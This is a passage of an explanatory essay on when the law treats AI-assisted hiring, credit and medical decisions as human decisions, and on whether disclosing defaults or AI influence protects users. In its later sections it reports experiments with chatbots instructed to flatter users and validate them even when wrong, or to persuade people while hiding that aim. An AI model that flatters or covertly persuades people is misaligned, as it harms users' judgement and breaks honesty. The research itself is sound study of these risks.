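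To test the hiring page, a tester could include made-up vacancies, leave an outstanding applicant off each list, and count how often managers ask to see applicants who aren't listed. The tester knows what is wrong with these lists, so can compare the managers' responses with a right answer. But the test covers only the errors the tester thought of. For example, a tester who had never considered career breaks wouldn't find out whether managers notice that people with career breaks are missing.

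## When does the law treat the outcome as the human's decision?

Whether the law treats an outcome as the human's decision depends on the rule being applied, so a manager's approval of a hiring system's recommendation can count as a human decision for one purpose and an automated one for another. Some rules give people rights against decisions made by software alone, so courts have to settle whether the human had a real part in the decision. Others apply whenever a system influences the result, even if a person makes the final choice. Liability rules determine who compensates the person harmed, which can be a company that took no part in the decision.

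### The credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

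*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union ruling known as the SCHUFA judgment, limits when a company can avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person take the last step. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase the data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

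The court found that all three conditions of Article 22 applied to the score itself. The term "decision" was broad enough to include a calculation of somebody's creditworthiness. Software had produced the score automatically. The score affected OQ significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The court concluded that producing a score is already an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

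The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA. The bank could not have explained it either, because lenders generally don't have that information. The court therefore put the duty to explain on the party that has the information. The municipality that was considering a recruitment tool was in the same position as the bank, since only the tool's supplier knew how the scores were produced.

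The SCHUFA ruling leaves a good deal open. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. If the banks had looked into low scorers' circumstances and lent to a fair number of them, the same score might have counted only as preparation. The court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether 80% agreement with the score would have been enough. Agreement alone also doesn't prove influence, because a careful lender might have turned down the same people without a score. The court didn't have to address this, since the referring court had already found that lenders drew strongly on SCHUFA's figure.

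The applicant with the career break has little need of the SCHUFA judgment to rely on Article 22. The system removed six people without anyone looking at them, and the GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what the article covers. The judgment matters more for the second applicant on the manager's page. A person considered that applicant, but if managers approve the ticked name for almost every vacancy, the ranking may have played the determining role.

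The designer might not be in SCHUFA's position. SCHUFA was a "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it passed its scores to other controllers. Companies that sell hiring software often process applicants' data on the employer's instructions instead, in which case the employer has to justify the automated decision.

### Human involvement in the United Kingdom and California

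The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can specify by regulation which cases qualify.

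The word "meaningful" should stop an employer from relying on a manager who clicks without reading. It is less clear whether a manager who could have looked further and didn't was meaningfully involved. The Act refers to involvement in *taking* the decision, and a "show all" button that nobody pressed is weak evidence of that. An employer might still argue that, because the button was available, its managers were involved in rejecting all the hidden applicants.

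The UK also changed the consequences of classing a decision as solely automated. EU law prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. British organisations can now generally make them, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes the reforms as the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. The reforms weaken applicants' protection against automation, but they also reduce employers' incentive to add a token human at the end of the process.

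California has spelled out what the human must do. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains the state's regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer:

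1. knows how to interpret and use the output;
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information; and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The hiring manager could fail any part of this test. They fail the first part if nobody has told them that the score predicts whether a person will stay for two years. They fail the second if they read the page's description and never open the applications, and the third if head office overturns every decision that departs from the ranking. No reviewer saw any output for the six missing applicants.

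The regulations also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million. Businesses normally have to offer either a way to opt out of the technology or an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the result. But they don't have to offer either for a system they use solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer could therefore lose the argument about human involvement and still not have to offer the rejected applicant an appeal.

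### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado starts from the system's effect on the decision, whether or not the system replaced a person. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

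Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* describes choice architecture more directly than most laws. It covers systems that "materially influence" consequential decisions in fields such as employment, lending and housing. An output does this if it is more than a minor factor in the decision and affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully changing how people decide. On the hiring page, the filter constrains the options, the list ranks them, and the tick amounts to a recommendation.

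The law is weaker on descriptions because it exempts some tools that only summarise, organise or present information for a human, as long as they don't produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar inference that influences the outcome. In the online bookshop, how a chatbot described the books affected choices far more than their position did. A summary that praises one applicant but gives only a flat description of another could have a similar effect. A regulator could argue that such a summary is effectively a recommendation, but would first have to notice the slant.

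The state's Attorney General has to adopt detailed rules before the law takes effect. A draft of 11 August proposed two competing tests of influence, and regulators asked the public to help choose between them, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) describes the version of 6 October. That version presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output was about the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, showing, for example, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

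Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the system still triggers it. The objection is fair as a point of logic, and it also applies to the entropy measure, which counts agreement as the system's influence.

A presumption is easier to defend than a measurement, however, because the employer can rebut it. Regulators can't see whether a manager read the applications before approving the ticked name, but the employer can record this. An employer could even show how far its managers follow the tick by placing it at random when candidates are close. Since an employer can rebut the presumption by documenting real reviews, but not by collecting signatures alone, it still has an incentive to have humans review applications, contrary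 to what Crenshaw argues.

The presumption of influence may not apply to the hidden applicants, the group that the system affected most, because a manager who never saw an output about the person with the career break didn't review one. The law's own wording still covers them, because leaving them off the list constrained the decision. If the employer had told the system to drop everyone with a gap of more than a year, the employer could use that consistently applied rule to rebut the presumption under the October draft. Under the GDPR, however, software would still have rejected the applicant without anyone looking at the case.

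An employer doesn't necessarily break the law when a system influences an adverse decision. It must have given notice that it uses the system, and within 30 days it must describe the decision and the system's role in it. The applicant can ask how to correct wrong data, but not how to correct a score, and can request "meaningful human review" as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and may not "default to the system output".

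In California, therefore, a qualified human reviewer takes the system outside the rules, while in Colorado human review is mainly something the applicant can demand afterwards. The August draft of Colorado's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of an employer whose system recommends people for promotion. Two human reviewers check the recommendations, but the employer must still tell an unsuccessful software developer that it used the system. The Colorado Attorney General set the formal hearing for 26 October (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*), so the final rules may differ from both drafts.

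### What the human must be able to do

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final choice. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or performs a preparatory task.

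Under the AI Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that scores applicants on how long they are likely to stay is profiling them, so the hiring system can't use the Act's exemption from high-risk status. Its designer might argue that a shortlist only prepares for the manager's assessment. SCHUFA tried a similar argument about its scores, and the AI Act leaves even less room for it. A program that merely converts CVs into one format could probably use the exemption.

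Article 14 then sets out what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
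- intervene or stop the system safely.

The designer must build these abilities into the system or identify measures for the deployer to take. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer that gives a manager 90 seconds per application would struggle to show that it provides the necessary support. Article 50 sets separate duties to tell people about certain AI systems and AI-generated content.

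Article 14 is mostly about outputs that the overseer can see. A manager can override a recommendation, but overriding an omission requires knowing what the system left out. A regulator could read the duty to understand a system's limitations as covering omissions and require, for instance, a "show all" button, but the text doesn't mention one. The article also requires only that people can remain aware of automation bias, and a manager who is aware of it can still approve the ticked name out of habit.

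None of this binds employers yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

American medical law uses the human's ability to check a system differently, to help decide whether software is regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the clinician to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so a system that classifies moles from photographs remains a device.

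The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said in its 2022 guidance that clinicians making time-critical decisions are unlikely to have time for an independent review. It also treated software that gives a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as outside the exemption. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations, saying it would not generally enforce the device rules where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor may then see only one option, as in a pseudo-choice, but for a medical reason that the doctor can check.

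This condition determines who checks the software, not who is to blame for a bad diagnosis. If clinicians can examine the basis of the software's advice, the law leaves the checking to them; otherwise, the FDA oversees the product. This division is sensible in principle, but it depends on what the software lets doctors do rather than what they actually do. Colorado exempts medical devices under FDA oversight from its notice and review duties.

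Time and the ability to check matter even more in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with the laws of war, argues in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict: A human-centred approach* (2019) that AI should support human decision-makers, not replace them, above all in decisions that can cost lives. The ICRC has called for a ban on certain autonomous weapons, but it treats systems that suggest targets to a commander as tools whose use needs limits. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to judge whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm belong to people. A commander who approves a suggested target therefore can't pass those duties to the software, and needs enough time and information to make the judgements. On this view, an approval given in seconds may fail to meet these legal duties even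 if it follows procedure.

### Who pays when the shortlist discriminates?

*Mobley v. Workday*, a closely watched case on hiring software, began in a federal court in California in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, which designed the software, and not the employers.

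American discrimination law mostly targets employers, so Mobley needed a reason for it to apply to a software company. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated some of their applicant screening to it. She distinguished software that recommends some candidates and rejects others from a tool that mechanically applies an employer's criteria. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, supported Mobley's theory.

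In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. These applicants had different qualifications and had applied for different jobs. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that the court still saw a common policy in the alleged use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. Workday can ask the court to revisit the approval after both sides exchange evidence.

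The main dispute since then has been about "disparate impact", where a practice disadvantages a protected group without anyone intending it. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring such claims, and that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday also failed in June 2026 to have the California law claims removed, and in July the judge refused to let it immediately appeal the ruling on age claims.

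These rulings settle who can be sued and for what, but by July 2026 the court had not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Disparate impact theory is well suited to a default or filter that nobody meant to be unfair, because applicants don't have to show that anyone intended the result. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using this theory in civil rights enforcement. That order makes private lawsuits such as Mobley's more important.

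Colorado's new law requires courts hearing cases under the state's discrimination laws to divide responsibility between the companies that designed and deployed the system according to their relative fault. A designer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the designer intended, documented or marketed it. The law voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, which limits the indemnification clauses that the American Medical Association has complained about in healthcare. It creates no new right for individuals to sue, but it leaves existing rights in place and provides that using an automated system is no defence.

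This division doesn't include the manager. In the United States, most federal appeals courts do not hold individual supervisors personally liable under the main employment discrimination law. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 can make an employee liable alongside the employer. The employee has a defence if they reasonably relied on the employer's statement that the conduct was lawful. A manager whose employer had vouched for the system might use this defence, though probably not after colleagues had warned that it marked people down for career breaks.

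The applicant would still need to connect the career break to a protected group, because neither country generally prohibits employers from counting gaps in a CV against applicants. The applicant might show that the filter excluded far more women than men, for example because women more often take time off to care for relatives. The employer could then try to justify the criterion.

### Negligence and defective products

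Professional negligence depends on what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done. English courts apply the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. Since 1997 courts have also required that this opinion withstand logical analysis. Whether a doctor followed or rejected an AI system's advice therefore does not by itself determine whether the doctor was negligent.

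What counts as reasonable will change as the systems spread. If most specialists use a reliable system, ignoring it may become harder to defend. Mock jurors have already rated doctors who gave the dose a system recommended somewhat more favourably. But a profession can also adopt a habit of approving outputs without checking them, and a court can reject a common practice that fails the requirement of logical analysis.

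Negligence law offers a rejected applicant little help, because employers generally owe applicants no duty of care to choose the best one. The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't help either. It covers products, expressly including software and AI systems, that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent, but the harm must be death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that the person didn't use professionally. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't qualify by themselves, so an applicant can't claim under the directive just for missing out on a job.

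Suppose a defect causes a diagnostic system to classify a cancerous mole as harmless, and a careless doctor approves the result. Under the directive, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. The patient has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

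The human's final choice thus has less weight in this directive than anywhere else in the law of AI-assisted decisions. A doctor who makes the final decision may share the blame with the manufacturer, but that decision doesn't protect the manufacturer from the patient's claim. The patient must still show that the product was defective, and a wrong diagnosis alone may not prove this, since even a good diagnostic system makes some mistakes.

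### Where the tests disagree about the manager

The hiring page contains two kinds of outcome. Six applicants were eliminated without anyone reading about them, and the manager chose the applicant whose name was ticked over one other after looking at both.

| Rule | The six hidden applicants | The listed applicant who lost |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Probably an automated decision | The manager's decision, unless the ranking almost always settles the result |
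| UK data protection law | Probably an automated decision | The manager's decision, if the involvement was meaningful |
| California regulations | An automated decision, if the employer is large enough for the rules to apply | The manager's decision, if all three parts of the test are met |
| Colorado law | The system influenced the decision | The system influenced the decision, unless the employer can rebut this |
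| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | High-risk duties apply | High-risk duties apply |

The first column shows the most agreement, because data protection rights belong to each individual. The employer thinks of the decision as the appointment, which a manager made, while the applicant with the career break thinks of it as the rejection, in which no human took part. If a rule applies to the rejection, the manager's selection of someone else does not make that rejection a human decision.

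Suppose the manager reads both listed applications closely and then approves the ticked name. Under the GDPR and the British rule, that is very likely a human decision. In California, it is a human decision only if the manager also knew how to interpret the score. In Colorado, the October draft would presume against the employer, who would need records of the manager's reading. Under the AI Act, the manager's care does not affect whether the high-risk duties apply.

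If the manager approves the name without reading anything, the decision is clearly automated under California's test, and it should be under the British test too. Under the GDPR, much depends on whether a court counts an unthinking click as human involvement, and on how often managers follow the tick. The result in Colorado is the same as before, except that the employer now has no evidence to rebut the presumption. None of these tests settles whether the manager deserves blame, because a manager can negligently fail to do the job even when the decision counts as automated for data protection purposes.

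### Do rules on human oversight make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies on how governments may use algorithms with research on how people work with automated advice. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting the system's errors and correcting its biases. He argues that by assuming people can, the policies give legitimacy to flawed systems that governments might otherwise have had to abandon. Agencies and vendors can then blame the human when something goes wrong.

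Much of the evidence on automation bias supports Green's view that people can't do what the policies expect. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what governments would have done without the rule. Some might have dropped the system, and others might have run it with no human involved. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

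There is still a good case for keeping the rules. A rejected applicant who wants to explain a career break needs someone with the power to listen and reopen the decision. Requirements for training, authority and support also give the manager grounds to object when the employer allows four hours for twenty vacancies. People do overrule systems where their workplace expects it, as the doctors in the workplace AI study did. Green's evidence shows that human oversight often fails to catch errors, but it doesn't show that people affected by a decision would be better off with nobody to appeal to.

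His criticism is strongest where adding a human releases the employer from other duties. An employer that can escape the GDPR's restrictions or California's regulations by adding a reviewer has a reason to add one and to avoid looking too closely at what the reviewer does. The AI Act and Colorado's statute create less of this incentive, because a human reviewer doesn't by itself remove the designer's and deployer's duties. Colorado would increase the incentive if its final rules accepted a signed form as proof of independent review.

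## Does disclosing the influence protect the user or shift the blame?

An employer that won't give managers more time or show them more applicants can still tell them how the system influences their choice. A notice takes only a line of text, and it could disclose any of five things.

| What the notice discloses | Example on the hiring page |
|---|---|
| That an AI system is involved | "AI software prepared this list." |
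| That someone set a default | "We ticked one name in advance, which makes people more likely to choose it." |
| Who benefits | "The software company earns a fee if you appoint someone today." |
| What the system's instructions are | "The system looks for people who will stay for two years." |
| What the system left out | "The system removed six applicants, including everyone with a career break." |

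Managers who use the page already know that software prepared the list. They would learn only from the notice about omissions that a strong applicant might be missing.

### Do defaults still work when people know about them?

The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that nudges such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, disclosing a default protects people by weakening its influence on them.

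In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested disclosure with an imaginary advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person wants if they become too ill to say. Participants decided about five life-prolonging treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. On some forms the comfort options were already ticked, and on others the options to prolong life were. Some participants learned about these defaults before they filled in the form, and the rest only afterwards.

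Among people who didn't know about the default, 46.9% chose comfort when the form favoured it and 30.2% when the form favoured prolonging life, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among people who knew, the gap was 10 points (50.7% against 41.2%). Loewenstein and colleagues say only that the notice may have weakened the default's effect. The notice was also unusually strong because it disclosed that other participants had received a form with the opposite default. That gave people little reason to read the ticks as a recommendation, but a manager has good reason to read the tick on the hiring page as one.

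All the participants then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The answers of people who had just learned about the default still differed by 11 points depending on which form they had started with. Telling managers about the tick afterwards and letting them reconsider might therefore undo only part of its effect.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, tested whether advance notice weakens a default in five of their seven experiments and found no evidence that it does. In one, they offered free hot chocolate at a university. For some people, a sign said that it came with whipped cream unless they asked otherwise; for others, the sign said that it came without. When a second sign explained the purpose of the default, 90% of people took cream if it was the default and 2% if it wasn't. Without the second sign, the figures were 100% and 6%.

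The other four experiments involved sharing personal details on an imaginary social network, signing up for extra paid surveys and, in two of them, choosing upgrades for an imaginary flat. Across the four, the default effect was *d* = 1.29 with disclosure and 1.16 without, which is not a significant difference.

In one of the experiments with flats, the landlord also disclosed why he wanted tenants to choose energy-saving upgrades, which was either to help the environment or to get himself a tax break. Tenants chose about one upgrade fewer when his reason was the tax break (7.9 out of 14, against 8.9). But they chose nearly six more when the upgrades were the default than when they had to ask for them (11.2 against 5.5). The default had about the same effect whichever reason he gave, and whether he explained its influence before or after they chose.

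### Why knowing about the tick doesn't cancel it

Steffel and colleagues argue that people fail to resist a disclosed default because they don't know how to correct for it. On their account, even when warned, people think of reasons to keep the default before reasons to switch, and they give the earlier reasons more weight.

A manager who knows that the tick favours the first applicant can't correct for it the way they could correct for bathroom scales that read two kilos too high, because they can't tell what they would have thought without the tick.

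Another possible explanation is that people understand the warning but don't make the effort to think the choice through. Steffel and colleagues tested this by making some participants spend at least 60 seconds considering their preferences, but the default's effect was just as strong. In their last two experiments, the effect weakened when people wrote down why they might prefer either option before choosing, which supports the idea that people need a method for weighing the options as well as a warning.

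### When disclosure strengthens the default

Telling people that a default may influence them is different from telling them its purpose, such as raising money for the climate. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) tested these two disclosures separately. They gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would donate to a climate protection fund.

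| Version | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 |
| Default of €8, no notice | €3.24 |
| Default, with a notice that it might influence the decision | €2.49 |
| Default, with a notice that it is meant to encourage higher contributions | €2.92 |
| Default, with both notices | €2.85 |

The four groups with a default did not differ significantly, but each had only about 40 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of 75 cents. The result is least clear for the notice about influence, because contributions in that group were not reliably higher than with no default at all. Bruns and colleagues had expected this notice to make people feel pushed around, but found no sign that it did.

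A notice can even make people more likely to keep the default. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019), in *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, asked people to imagine that a university had preselected some of their optional courses. For one group, the university explained that it had done this to influence their choice. A second group imagined working this out from an article about defaults, and a third received no explanation.

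When the university explained itself, 37.6% of participants changed their courses, compared with 53.0% of those who had worked it out and 51.2% of those who heard nothing. A repeat of the experiment in German gave the same pattern (65%, 76% and 80%). In a third experiment, people chose how long a study to take part in. The 8–10 minute option was picked by 11.3% when nothing was preselected, 27.1% when it was preselected, and 46.6% when the researchers also explained why.

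The university and the article gave much the same information, so the source must have made the difference. Paunov and colleagues found that people felt less deceived when the university was open with them, and that people who felt less deceived were more likely to keep the courses. They expect the advantage to shrink or disappear if the law requires the notice, or if the default benefits whoever set it at the other person's expense.

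Managers might therefore follow the tick more often if their employer chooses to explain it. That is good for applicants if the tick usually marks the better candidate, and bad for them if it doesn't.

### Warnings about AI advice

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

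One group saw no warning. A second saw a banner saying the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's morals (*d* = −0.18 and −0.16) and made people less inclined to use it again. But they did not significantly change how right people thought they had been, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

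The contrast between trust and influence is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The estimates for how right people felt were *d* = −0.08 and −0.09, with confidence intervals extending to about −0.2. A protective effect as large as the loss of trust is therefore still possible, although both would be small. If the result carries over to hiring, a warning could lead managers to trust the system less while still approving its choices.

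A more specific disclosure did better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was told to persuade them with facts and evidence, and not to reveal this goal. It behaved the same way for everyone, and only the disclosure varied.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
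|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A card and a permanent banner saying that the chatbot was AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed because it gave people information they already had. Even without a label, 98–99% of participants realised they were talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing one. The fuller card named the policy the chatbot would promote, quoted its instructions and disclosed that it had been instructed to hide its purpose. People who saw this card silently argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure.

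### Does the wording explain the difference?

In the British experiment, telling people about the chatbot's aim and instructions made them more resistant to its influence. The researchers randomly assigned people one of two cards, which differed only in this information. But they tested disclosure of the aim, the method and the order to hide the aim together, so the experiment can't show which of these had this effect.

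The card's wording may also explain why it worked when the warnings about flattery did not, though this is less certain. The sycophancy banner said that the chatbot *may* agree with people who are wrong. Each user could accept this and still think they were right on this occasion, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest general warnings may fail because people don't apply them to themselves. The British card said what this chatbot would try to do in this conversation, so users could not accept it and still think it didn't apply to them.

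However, the two experiments also differed in other ways. People would like to believe flattery about themselves, but they may be indifferent to a campaign for a policy. In the online bookshop, a warning and "Sponsored" labels also made little difference, so disclosing a commercial aim is not always enough. Settling the question would require showing users of a flattering chatbot its actual instructions.

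Even the most effective disclosure left half of the chatbot's effect in place. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices. Their participants read the notice once, for at least ten seconds, whereas a manager might see the same text above every vacancy for a year.

Both experiments measured what people thought after a conversation, and neither removed any options. Somebody who distrusts an argument can discount it, but a manager who distrusts a shortlist still can't consider applicants whose names they have never seen.

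In theory, more transparency doesn't always give consumers more protection. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) models a platform that displays some products prominently and recommends products to consumers. In the model, explaining how products become prominent can benefit both the platform and its consumers. If the platform must also reveal how it chooses its recommendations, it earns even more, but consumers with moderate prior beliefs lose what they had gained. Some consumers with low prior beliefs do better when recommendations are transparent. These results come from a mathematical model, not from observations of real shoppers.

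### What Article 50 requires and what it leaves out

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It contains four duties to disclose.

| What it covers | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots | Designer | Make sure people know that they are dealing with AI |
| Systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video | Designer | Mark the output so that software can detect it |
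| Systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to them |
| Deepfakes, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

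None of the four duties requires anyone to disclose a default, a commercial interest, a system's instructions or a missing option. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude recommender systems from the chatbot duty. They also exclude decision-support software that shows users an output without letting them interact with it, which describes the hiring page.

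Adding a chat window might not change this. The guidelines, which are not binding, treat it as obvious that an assistant is AI if only properly trained staff use it, and give as examples assistants for human resources and diagnostic assistants for health professionals. These exemptions are reasonable, because telling such users they are dealing with AI would add nothing. But the Article doesn't require anybody to tell them anything more useful.

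The European Commission says that the chatbot notice should help people avoid relying too much on a system and adjust their trust in it. The experiments with chatbots give little support for this, since a plain AI label did not measurably change people's opinion of the chatbot or its influence on them. The guidelines require AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking and buying, to disclose on whose behalf they are acting as well as that they are AI. This tells people something about whose interests an agent serves, but not what it has been told to achieve.

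Other EU laws fill some of the gaps. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their rankings, and consumer law prohibits misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, employers that use a high-risk system will also have to tell applicants, but this notice won't help the manager judge the list.

Publishers must label AI-written text unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Human responsibility can thus replace disclosure. This makes sense for an editor who can read the whole article and change any sentence, but much less sense for a manager who can see only two of eight applicants.

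### Does a warning make the user responsible?

The manager's best excuse for passing over the applicant with the career break was not knowing that the system tends to mark such people down. If that tendency is now disclosed on the page, the manager can no longer use that excuse.

Whether a warning fairly shifts blame to the manager depends on what the manager can do about the fault. If the page has a "show all" button and the employer allows time to use it, the manager can check the full list and correct the problem. A manager who ignores the warning then deserves more blame than one who never saw it. If there is no button, the manager can only complain or refuse the list. They now have a duty to speak up, but the employer still has to fix the filter, just as a building owner who puts up an "icy steps" sign should still put down salt.

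A vague notice such as "AI can make mistakes, so please check the results" is worse, because it applies to every list and identifies no particular error. An employer that gives a manager 90 seconds per application has also made checking impossible. The notice is mainly useful to the employer, which can later say that it warned the manager. If the employer used the notice to avoid explaining why it hid six applicants, that would be agency laundering.

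The European Commission stresses that complying with the disclosure rules in Article 50 doesn't show that a system or its use is lawful.

No experiment described here measured whether people blame a user more after a warning. The experiment by Leib and colleagues provides indirect evidence, since participants punished a selfish choice more heavily when the chooser had ignored advice to be generous. People might also judge a manager more harshly for ignoring a warning, but a warning doesn't recommend a choice as that advice did.

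The evidence is better that disclosure can improve the reputation of whoever makes it. Tenants rated the landlord's conduct as more ethical when he explained the default's influence before they chose rather than afterwards (4.98 against 4.42 out of 7), and they were more willing to deal with him again (4.71 against 3.95). His openness made them somewhat more willing even when he wanted the tax break. Disclosure did not make the default less effective.

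The British chatbot experiment found the opposite. People who read the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. One likely reason is that the instructions included an order to hide the chatbot's purpose, whereas the landlord seemed to be hiding nothing. A company that writes its own notice will naturally prefer to appear as open as the landlord did.

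### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

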